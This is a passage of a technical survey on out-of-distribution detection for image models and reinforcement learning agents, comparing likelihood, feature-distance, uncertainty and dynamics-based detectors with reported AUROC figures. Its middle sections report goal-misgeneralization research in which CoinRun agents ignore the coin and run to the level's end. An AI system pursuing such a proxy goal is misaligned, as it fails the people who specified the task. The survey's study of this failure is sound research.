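Narrowing the small networks inside the coupling layers, so that they couldn't just copy neighbouring pixels, corrected the order for clothing and digits but not quite for CelebA and SVHN. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (Srivastava, Jain and Thigle, 2022) tested two of the proposed changes on another pair of datasets. Training on a sample of the anomalies lowered the AUROC from about 0.78 with an ordinary flow to 0.74, and adding a new masking pattern lowered it to 0.70.

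Kirichenko and colleagues found that training the flow on image features instead of pixels helped far more. They extracted 1,792 features from each image with EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC on pixels | AUROC on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.56 | 1.00 |
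| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.06 is much worse than guessing. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise it to 0.94, but would lower the last row from 0.98 to 0.02. With the features, every pair scores above 0.5 without this reversal, although 0.73 for objects against house numbers is still modest.

The choice of features also matters. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) replaced the flow with a diffusion model. On pixels, it still gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. They then tried features from two networks of the same design, both trained on ImageNet without labels. The average AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar images was 0.87 with DINO, which learns to give different crops of one image similar features, and 0.64 with MAE, which learns to fill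 in missing patches. MAE's training task is close to what a coupling layer does, so this result fits Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation fairly well.

### Correcting the likelihood

Other researchers still computed likelihood from pixels but corrected the score for the background. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues proposed the likelihood ratio, which uses a second model that captures mainly the background of the training images. They divide an image's likelihood under the main model by its likelihood under the background model, so that backgrounds that are easy to predict cancel out.

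The complexity correction uses an ordinary image compressor, such as PNG, in place of the second model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images always got the highest likelihoods. The correction therefore accounts for the image's compressed size, so a plain image needs a higher likelihood than a detailed one to count as normal.

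An image can have too high a likelihood to be normal. If 7,056 numbers are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, the most probable list is all zeros, but a real sample is almost never near it. The sample's L2 distance from the all-zero list is almost always close to √7,056 = 84, because there are vastly more lists at that distance than near zero. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests for typicality by flagging images whose likelihood is far from the training average in either direction. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this cannot work when unfamiliar images have the same range of likelihoods as familiar ones.

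Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compared these corrections on ten pairs of datasets, all with the same type of flow. Five of the pairs show how uneven the results are (figures are AUROC):

| Training → unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
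| CelebA → SVHN | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Digits → clothing | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

All three corrections improve results on the well-known failure case in the first row, but each does worse than chance on at least one other row. Plain likelihood was already nearly perfect at separating digits from clothing. The complexity correction makes the results there much worse because it lowers the anomaly scores of detailed images, and in this case the detailed images are the anomalies.

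An identity from *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), which Kim and Yoon build on, shows that better training would not remove the problem. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q that of unfamiliar ones and M the model. Then

average log-likelihood on P − average log-likelihood on Q = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and the entropy H measures how varied a distribution is. Even for a perfect model, where KL(P‖M) is zero, the whole difference can be negative if the unfamiliar images are much less varied than the familiar ones, because H(Q) − H(P) is then a large negative number.

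Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images whose features are less similar to those of the training set. The full method and a version that gave the flow only the noise both reached an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Feature similarity alone scored slightly higher, so the flow contributes nothing on this pair of datasets.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that whether an image comes from outside the training distribution depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. The background model and the PNG compressor may be seen as stand-ins for the numerator, which may explain why each works only for certain kinds of anomaly.

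They also give an example of a model that is accurate but useless. Suppose the training set has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many cats as dogs overall. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the breeds correctly will rate any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat. To detect other animals, the model should use only the categories "dog" and "cat", and someone has to choose them. Li and colleagues find typicality just as arbitrary, because the all-zero list is highly unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its values.

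### Diffusion models and reconstruction error

Diffusion models generate far better images than flows, but their likelihood hardly detects anomalies any better. In Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), *DUO*, the diffusion likelihood averaged an AUROC of 0.584 over 12 pairs of datasets, and the complexity correction lowered it to 0.576. A typicality test reached 0.701. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from combining typicality with a diffusion model, but its test anomalies were SVHN, flat images and random noise, which all differ from photographs in their simplest statistics.

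Reconstruction error worked better, at 0.817. The detector adds noise to an image, lets the diffusion model remove it, and measures the squared L2 distance to the original. The idea is that a model can restore only the kind of image it was trained on. Javid and colleagues show why this sometimes fails. If the training images lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar ones lie halfway between them, heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from. The model's best estimate is then the average of the two sheets, which is where the unfamiliar images are, so it restores them more accurately than its own training images.

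The DUO detector also measures how strongly features inside the diffusion model react to small changes in the image, which raises the average to 0.897. DUO is close to perfect when the datasets look very different, but for a model trained on CIFAR-100, it scores 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against CelebA.

### How reconstruction loses small objects

Reconstruction also shapes what many reinforcement learning agents learn. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and a decoder network that redraws the frame from that list. Training usually minimises the squared pixel error, which is the square of the L2 distance. In the crosswalk frame, leaving out the pedestrian adds 8 × 0.6² = 2.88 to the error, and getting every pixel wrong by 0.02 adds 7,056 × 0.02² = 2.82. If the list is too short to hold everything, storing a faint variation in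 the light reduces the error about as much as storing the pedestrian.

Dreamer, an agent that depends on this kind of training, learns a world model that compresses frames into a latent state and predicts how that state will change after each action. The agent then practises on the predicted sequences. *Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) reports that small or thin objects, including ones the robot needed for its task, disappeared from Dreamer's reconstructions or appeared in the wrong place, a problem the paper calls "object vanishing". The textures that fill most of the image dominate the error, so the encoder gets only a weak training signal from the small objects.

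They removed the decoder and trained the encoder to match each latent state to its own frame among many others. On five simulated robot tasks where Dreamer had lost objects, this version scored best among the agents they compared. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) also drops the reconstruction and trains the model to predict future reward and the agent's previous actions. It performed better than DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, when unrelated videos replaced the background.

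Without reconstruction, a model loses a detailed training signal, and rewards alone are often too sparse to replace it. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) keeps reconstruction but uses masks to limit it to the parts of the image that matter for the task, such as the robot arm and the object it handles. This works if someone can identify those parts in advance.

In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) let the agent learn the mask. A small network dims parts of each frame before the encoder receives it, and the decoder reconstructs only what is left. To keep the network from dimming everything, they also train the model to infer the agent's last action from the change between two frames. The agent matched DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and beat it when the scene contained distractions.

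This way of choosing what to keep could be risky for a car. The movement of the road is enough to show that the car braked, so the action signal does little to make the model keep a pedestrian in the picture, and the model would have to learn to do so from rewards. The network also computes its mask from the previous latent state, before the new frame arrives. If a pedestrian steps out in a part of the scene that the mask has dimmed, the encoder receives only a faint image of them.

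## Distances between a trained network's features

A policy network must extract the information it needs to choose an action, so its features are an obvious choice for measuring similarity. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The next-to-last layer produces a list of features, often several hundred, and the last layer takes weighted sums of them to score each action. To brake for the pedestrian and drive on without one, the driving agent needs different features for the two frames. When a cloud darkens the scene, the right action stays the same, so training does not require the features to reflect the change. Feature distance could therefore be larger for the missing pedestrian than for the darker frame, which is not the case for L2 distance.

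### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats all features alike, although some vary far more than others among normal frames. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to agents that play Atari video games. With image classifiers, researchers group the training images by label. An agent has no labels, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues grouped frames by the action the agent took. For each action c, they computed the mean μ_c of the features f(s) and their covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A new frame's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest group:

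M(s) = minimum over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

If the features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by that feature's variance. Suppose that among the frames where a car braked, one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.1. A new frame that differs from the mean only in the first feature, by 2, has a squared distance of 1. A frame that differs only in the second, by 0.5, has a squared distance of 25.

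The threshold comes from statistical theory. If each group's features follow a bell curve, at least 95 percent of normal frames should score below 67.5 when there are 50 features. Stray frames in the normal data can distort the means and covariances, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried a robust version that estimates both from the most tightly packed subset of frames. Half of the test frames were anomalous, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent. The table shows some results for frames from a different game.

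| Agent's own game | Unfamiliar frames from | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Asterix | 50.4 | 90.6 |
| Asterix | Space Invaders | 49.4 | 46.4 |
| Enduro | Fishing Derby | 78.4 | 95.9 |
| Fishing Derby | Tutankham | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| Tutankham | Enduro | 99.1 | 94.9 |

The plain version's accuracy was between 49 and 52 percent on eight of the twelve pairs of games, while the robust version's exceeded 80 percent on ten. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so a figure near 50 percent may only reflect a badly placed threshold. The robust version's success is also weak evidence that it responds to meaning, because Müller and colleagues objected to this kind of test.

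### Policy entropy and value uncertainty

Other scores use the network's outputs. Many policies assign a probability π(a | s) to each action a, and the entropy measures how evenly they spread these probabilities:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

The sum runs over all actions. With three actions, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and three equal probabilities give the maximum of 1.10. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) expected training to lower the entropy in situations the agent had practised and leave it higher elsewhere.

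They tested this on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. Each agent trained on four levels, and newly generated levels counted as unfamiliar. Of the 40 agents, 8 learned to get the coin reliably, and their entropy at the end of training gave AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.76. After a single training update, the same agents' AUROCs had been higher, between 0.71 and 0.78. An agent has learned very little by then, so the early scores probably reflect how the levels look more than what the agent has practised.

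Entropy also measures the agent's indecision, which is different from unfamiliarity. It is 0.69 at a familiar fork where left and right are equally good, but close to zero in an unfamiliar scene where the agent confidently drives on.

Some agents instead learn a value for each action, which is the discounted reward they can expect after taking it. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the uncertainty of this estimate as an anomaly score. One way to measure it is to train an ensemble, a set of estimators that start from different random weights, and compute the variance of their outputs. The variance is 0.03 if three estimators value braking at 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2, and 16.7 if they value it at 4, 9 and 14. Training brings the estimates closer together in the situations it covers, but they can remain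 far apart in others.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, used ten estimators that shared most of their network. It classified data as out-of-distribution when the variance of the estimates was more than one standard deviation above its training average. Ensembles detected altered environments reliably, and they did better when the alterations were larger. Dropout, which needs less computation because it gets varied outputs from a single network by randomly switching off parts of it, did not detect altered environments reliably.

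Later results were more mixed. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum. On the cart task, an ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, reached when the pole was four times its usual length, while dropout's best was 0.780. On the pendulum task, dropout did better, with a best AUROC of 0.727 against the ensemble's 0.619. Each figure is the best over many altered versions of the task, so typical results were lower.

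Li and colleagues argue that unlimited training data would remove all uncertainty about a model's weights, and with it the uncertainty those weights contribute for every input, including kinds that never occurred in training. They trained the last layer of a classifier to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks while tracking the uncertainty in that layer's weights. Detection of unfamiliar kinds of input got worse as the training data grew. The argument assumes that enough data determines the weights, which need not be true of a large network, but it suggests that more data could make such a detector less useful.

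### The coin at the end of the level

All of these scores depend on which features the network has learned, and training rewards any feature that correlates with success. In CoinRun, the only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Heading for the coin and heading for the far right had earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not favour the intended goal.

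An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A program that always moves right and jumps at random got it in 55.50 percent. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate on 950 frames, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, even though the value estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimates value had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.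 Policy entropy and value uncertainty can therefore respond to different things even within one agent.

In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although a designer who thinks of the goal as "the line" would call the gem an anomaly.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could cope with coins anywhere. The failure was harder to fix in mazes, where agents kept using the cheese's usual location near the upper right corner as a guide until Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over quite a large region.

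Someone has to know about a correlation before they can break it this way. The method also helps little with the crosswalk if nobody crossed the road during training, because the policy never needed a feature for pedestrians. The occupied and the empty crosswalk may then have nearly identical features.

### Asking for help too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors would respond to the moved coin. Whenever the detector raised an alarm, an expert agent that had trained with moved coins chose the next action. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin when the expert chose a given share of the actions.

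The five tested scores based on the action probabilities, including entropy, all did better than never asking for help. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

Another detector, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. It did better with the agent's features than with raw frames, but it only matched an agent that asked for help at random moments. Random asking clearly beat the five action-based scores. A random request often comes early in the level, when the expert can still steer the agent to the coin.

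To test whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than any of the detectors. The helper given raw frames asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given the agent's features asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. This is fairly strong evidence, since information about the coin's location would have helped the second helper decide when to ask. Training a classifier to find the coin in the features would be a more direct test.

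*YRC-Bench* (2025) turned this comparison of action-based scores and Deep SVDD into a benchmark that also covers grid worlds and robot tasks with language instructions.

### New classes or a new look

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of whether detectors respond to meaning, because researchers can vary an image's class and appearance separately. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) started from classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They selected 31,807 images of 637 other classes from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, so that the classes would be new but the style of photograph would stay the same. They left out classes that people can't tell apart from the training classes, such as violas, which look like violins.

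They tested nine detectors on 13 classifiers. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors, including the confidence baseline MSP.

| Detector | New classes from another source | New classes from the same source | New classes against sketches of familiar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| MaxLogit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM (features and outputs) | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
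| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ViM was well ahead of MSP when the new classes came from a different source than the familiar ones, but its advantage disappeared when both came from the same source. Sketches count as normal in the last column because they show familiar classes, but all five detectors usually rated them as more anomalous than photographs of unfamiliar classes. The two detectors that use only feature distances did worst, although features were supposed to be less tied to appearance than pixels.

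A small change in an image's appearance can make ViM rate it as less normal. ViM rated a photograph of an ostrich as more normal than 99 percent of the new-class images. After Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on the photograph, ViM rated it as more normal than only 61.6 percent of them, although the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98 percent confidence.

Detectors were also run on networks with random weights. These networks had not been trained on any images, so every AUROC should have been about 0.5. It was about 0.5 for new classes, but the detectors flagged blurred images as anomalous and rated noisy ones as more normal than ordinary photographs. Some of the detectors' sensitivity to image appearance therefore exists before training, which may also explain why policy entropy worked best after a single update.

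### Are the detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that refining these scores will not solve the problem. A feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and an uncertainty score measures how uncertain the classifier's choice of label is. An input from a different distribution can still have ordinary features and receive a confident label. For example, they trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The task did not require features that separate cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

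A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes the classifier unsure of the label even though such photographs are common in its training data. Uncertainty scores barely separated these photographs from images of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about familiar photographs.

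To estimate how much of the error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector doesn't have the unfamiliar images in advance, so they treated the classifier's remaining errors as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was more than 5 percent even for the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear detector might do somewhat better, so this is not a strict limit.

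Irrelevant features caused further errors. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated the anomalies raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of unfamiliar plants and animals. Features give a shorter list of properties than pixels, but as in the ugly duckling theorem, someone still has to decide how to weight them.

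Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier works only if the training examples for that class resemble the later anomalies. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

One possible reply is that detecting a different distribution is the wrong aim. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of more than 30 methods, describes the goal as detecting inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". It also addresses some older complaints about the tests, for instance by removing 1,207 TinyImageNet images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

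Measuring uncertainty makes more sense if the aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also tested this, counting both new-class images and misclassified familiar ones as cases to flag. MSP reached an AUROC of 0.869 on ImageNet-OOD, higher than all the newer detectors. This answers part of the critique for an engineer who cares more about errors than about where the inputs come from. But measuring uncertainty doesn't help with confident errors, such as an agent running past a coin.

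### Evidence that features group states by meaning

Agents' features seem to capture more than appearance. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) studied agents in CoinRun and three other games that generate new levels automatically. They added a small network that compresses the agent's features to two numbers while keeping similar states close together. A second component divides the resulting map into eight clusters and passes the cluster number back to the policy. Both train alongside the agent.

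In the game Ninja, the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the right end of the level. One cluster contains moments when the agent walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to a higher one. Another contains moments when the next ledge is at the same height or lower. The scenery varies widely within each cluster.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal compared trained and untrained networks by measuring the pixel distance between each frame and the average image of its cluster. In Ninja, the mean distance rose from 88 before training to 142 after, and it also rose in the other two games they measured. The trained networks' clusters therefore contained frames that look less alike. This counts against the idea that the clusters only reflect pixel similarity, but sorting the frames at random would probably also raise the distance.

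The stronger evidence is a study in which fifteen people watched video clips, sorted by cluster, from two of three games. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with three statements, one of which was that the clips in each cluster consistently showed the same skill. The average ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50. However, the evaluators were also given a description of each skill, and they did not rate clips sorted by another method, such as by pixels or by the agent's next action. The added components also made the clusters denser, so an ordinary agent's features may be less neatly grouped.

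Some clusters are also based on shortcuts. In Ninja, the wall at the right end put states in a cluster that seemed to represent approaching the mushroom. In one episode, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time with the wall in view but no mushroom, and it stayed in that cluster throughout. In Jumper, where a radar display points to a carrot, the researchers erased the carrot from a frame, and the frame stayed in the cluster for "touching the carrot". They warn that a car could likewise rely on a sensor that indicates an empty road while its passengers can see people crossing.

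Engineers could use the same kind of edit to check a driving agent before relying on its features. They would erase the pedestrian from one copy of a recorded frame, darken another copy, and use the detector's distance measure to see how far each edit moves the features. If darkening moves them further, no threshold on that distance will flag the erased pedestrian without also flagging the darkening.

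## Changes in the environment's dynamics as the test of meaning

Pixel distances, likelihoods and network features are all based on what a frame contains. An agent also observes the results of its actions, so a detector can check whether those actions still have the same effects as in training. If a car slows down less than it used to when it brakes, the dynamics have changed, even if every camera frame looks ordinary.

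In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) built a detector on this idea and proposed a definition of "semantic anomaly". The term usually refers to a new class, which has no direct counterpart in reinforcement learning because an agent's data contain states, actions and rewards, but no label space. The agent's actions are a poor substitute for labels because equally good policies can act differently in the same state, although the Mahalanobis detector for Atari games used actions this way.

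### Defining meaning by consequences

Haider and colleagues call a change semantic if it alters the transition function, so that the same action in the same state leads to different results. They don't count noise in the observations as semantic, because it hides part of the state from the agent but does not change the transition function.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) define two kinds of anomaly by whether the environment's dynamics change. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations but not the dynamics, while a semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, P(s′ | s, a). One event can do both. In their example, ice from a hailstorm disturbs a self-driving car's camera images and also makes the road slippery.

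Faults in carrying out the agent's actions count as semantic. If a worn motor delivers only 80 percent of the commanded force, the same command leads to a different next state.

The table applies these definitions to the crosswalk.

| Change | Should the car act differently? | Type of anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image gets slightly darker | No | Sensory |
| A smudge on the lens hides the pedestrian | No, it should still brake | Sensory |
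| The pedestrian has left | Yes | None, just another state |
| Gravity is 1 percent stronger | Hardly | Semantic |
| The road is icy | Yes | Semantic |
| A new law requires cars to stop for people waiting at the kerb | Yes | None |

The definitions classify changes by where they enter the agent's loop, not by how much they affect the task. The smudge counts as merely sensory because the pedestrian is still there and the car would still hit them. A tiny change in gravity counts as semantic even though the car can ignore it.

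The new law falls outside both definitions because it changes only the reward. Haider and colleagues first allow changes to any part of the MDP, but then narrow "semantic" to the transition function. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested changes to the rewards alone. The scores of their transition detectors stayed exactly the same, because these detectors don't use rewards. A simple control that did use them detected the change, with an AUROC that rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew.

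The deer is harder to classify. Haider and colleagues list "new semantic concepts" among the things that can shift the transition function, and a deer does move differently from a pedestrian. But if deer never happened to cross during training, one can equally say that the dynamics are the same and the agent has reached a state it hadn't visited before. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds another kind of anomaly, called state-based, in which the agent reaches a state it met too rarely in training, even though the environment works as before. The first pedestrian and the first deer would both be state-based anomalies.

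None of these definitions provides a distance between two states. The occupied and the empty crosswalk belong to the same environment and follow the same dynamics, so a definition based on changes in the dynamics can't determine how far apart they are. Such a definition classifies changes to an environment, and a detector built on it needs a separate measure of distance between states.

### Predicting the next state

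Haider and colleagues call their detector PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model). They run the trained agent in its training environment for 50 episodes and record every state, action and next state. They use nine tenths of this data to train an ensemble of five neural networks, each on its own random resample, and the remaining tenth to set the threshold.

Each network takes the current state and the agent's action and predicts a bell curve, with a mean and a variance, for each number in the next state. The variance accounts for randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind. Differences between the five networks' predictions reflect uncertainty that the training data did not resolve.

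While the agent operates, PEDM draws 200 samples from each network's bell curve, which gives 1,000 guesses at the next state. Once the agent has acted and the real next state s′ is known, PEDM computes an error for each guess g:

error = ((g₁ − s′₁)² + (g₂ − s′₂)² + … + (g_d − s′_d)²) / d

Here d is how many numbers the state contains. The smallest of the 1,000 errors is the anomaly score.

Suppose all five networks predict that the pole on the cart will be at an angle of 2.0 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the real angle is 2.05 degrees, at least one guess will almost certainly be very close, so the score is practically zero. If a gust has pushed the pole to 3.0 degrees, the best guess will typically be about 2.3, and the angle alone contributes an error of about 0.7² ≈ 0.5.

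Taking the smallest error means that one good guess is enough for a transition to count as normal. With unlimited guesses, one would be close to any transition, even an anomalous one, but Haider and colleagues didn't have this problem with 200 guesses per network. They also tried ignoring the real next state and scoring only how widely the guesses spread. This lowered the AUROC on severe disturbances to between 0.48 and 0.74. They suspect that the networks often make the same mistake with the same confidence, which is also a weakness of the ensembles that estimate an action's value.

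The error is the squared L2 distance divided by d, so PEDM has the same flaws as L2 distance. Those flaws do little harm in these tests, where a state consists of 5 to 23 physical measurements, such as angles and speeds, already chosen because they matter for the movement. On the crosswalk frame, the same formula would average the errors in the pedestrian's eight pixels with those in 7,048 others. Haider and colleagues tested only tasks in which the agent observes the full state, and leave partially observed tasks to future research.

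### Severe and minor disturbances

The tests of PEDM used four simulated control tasks. In each episode, one disturbance began at a random moment and lasted until the end. It changed the mass of the body, applied a constant force, or altered the agent's actions by multiplying them, shifting them or adding noise. Severe disturbances changed the original values by up to 100 percent and minor ones by 1 percent. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the types of disturbance.

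| Task | PEDM, severe | Best other detector, severe | PEDM, minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Pushing an object (Pusher) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Reaching for a target (Reacher) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The best of the other detectors was always a nearest-neighbour distance. On every task except reaching, it compared whole transitions (state, action and next state).

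PEDM detected the minor disturbances at close to chance level. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable under most circumstances, because these disturbances reduce the agent's reward by at most 1 percent.

That is sensible for an engineer, but it means that which semantic anomalies a detector should flag depends on the reward as well as the transition function. On the cart, the severe disturbances lowered the reward by only 2 percent because the policy corrected for them, yet PEDM detected them best of all. By the argument used to excuse the missed minor disturbances, most of those alarms were unnecessary. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that an environment can in theory change drastically without affecting the reward, and they exclude such cases.

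The early alarm is still defensible. On the reaching task, PEDM detected forces well even when they had lowered the reward only a little, so it could warn before the damage became serious. The task-driven detector of Farid and colleagues can raise an alarm only after the costs rise.

PEDM also flags sensory anomalies. On seven tasks with faulty sensors, its AUROC for random noise was at least 0.99. Slow sensor drift was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.57 on the cart and 0.63 on a walking robot. The prediction error is large whether the world behaved unexpectedly or a sensor gave a wrong reading, so an engineer can't tell from a high score which happened.

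### Noise that is correlated over time

In most of these tests, the noise was drawn afresh at every step. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that real faults often persist. Dust on a camera lens, for example, distorts every reading in much the same way. They therefore built tests in which only the pattern of the noise over time changes. An agent trains with a certain amount of random noise, and at some point in the episode the noise Y starts to depend on its own past:

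Y_t = φ · Y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ε_t is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the previous value carries over (0.95 in their illustration). In a variant, each value depends on the one two steps earlier. The overall strength of the noise stays the same. They create a sensory anomaly by adding the noise to the observation, or a semantic one by adding it to the state before the next transition.

PEDM did poorly on these tests. Its AUROC averaged 0.59 with noise on the observations and 0.57 with noise on the states. The main exception was the reaching task with one-step correlation in the observations, where it averaged 0.84. PEDM evaluates each transition separately, and a persistent error may be no larger at any single step than a random one.

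Their own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each number in the state and, instead of making predictions, computes several hundred statistics from them, such as the median, the number of peaks, and how strongly each value correlates with earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It splits the training data at random values until each point stands alone, and rates a new point as more anomalous the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with noise on the observations and in 11 of 12 with noise on the states.

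Nasvytis and colleagues also tried ten of Haider and colleagues' severe disturbances, and there the order reversed. PEDM beat DEXTER on nine of them, usually by a wide margin (0.98 against 0.55 for noisy actions on the cart, for example). Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

### Two statistics instead of hundreds

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept DEXTER's design but replaced its 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the ten values in the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

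similarity = c · exp(−D / σ²)

D is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each of the others, and c and σ are constants. The similarity is c if all ten values are equal and falls towards zero as the latest value moves away from the rest.

DEEDEE scored higher than DEXTER in 16 of 24 tests with correlated noise and higher than PEDM in 23. It trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER. On the severe disturbances, it scored about the same as PEDM or higher on the pushing task but much lower on the reaching task, where PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of the five disturbances and DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

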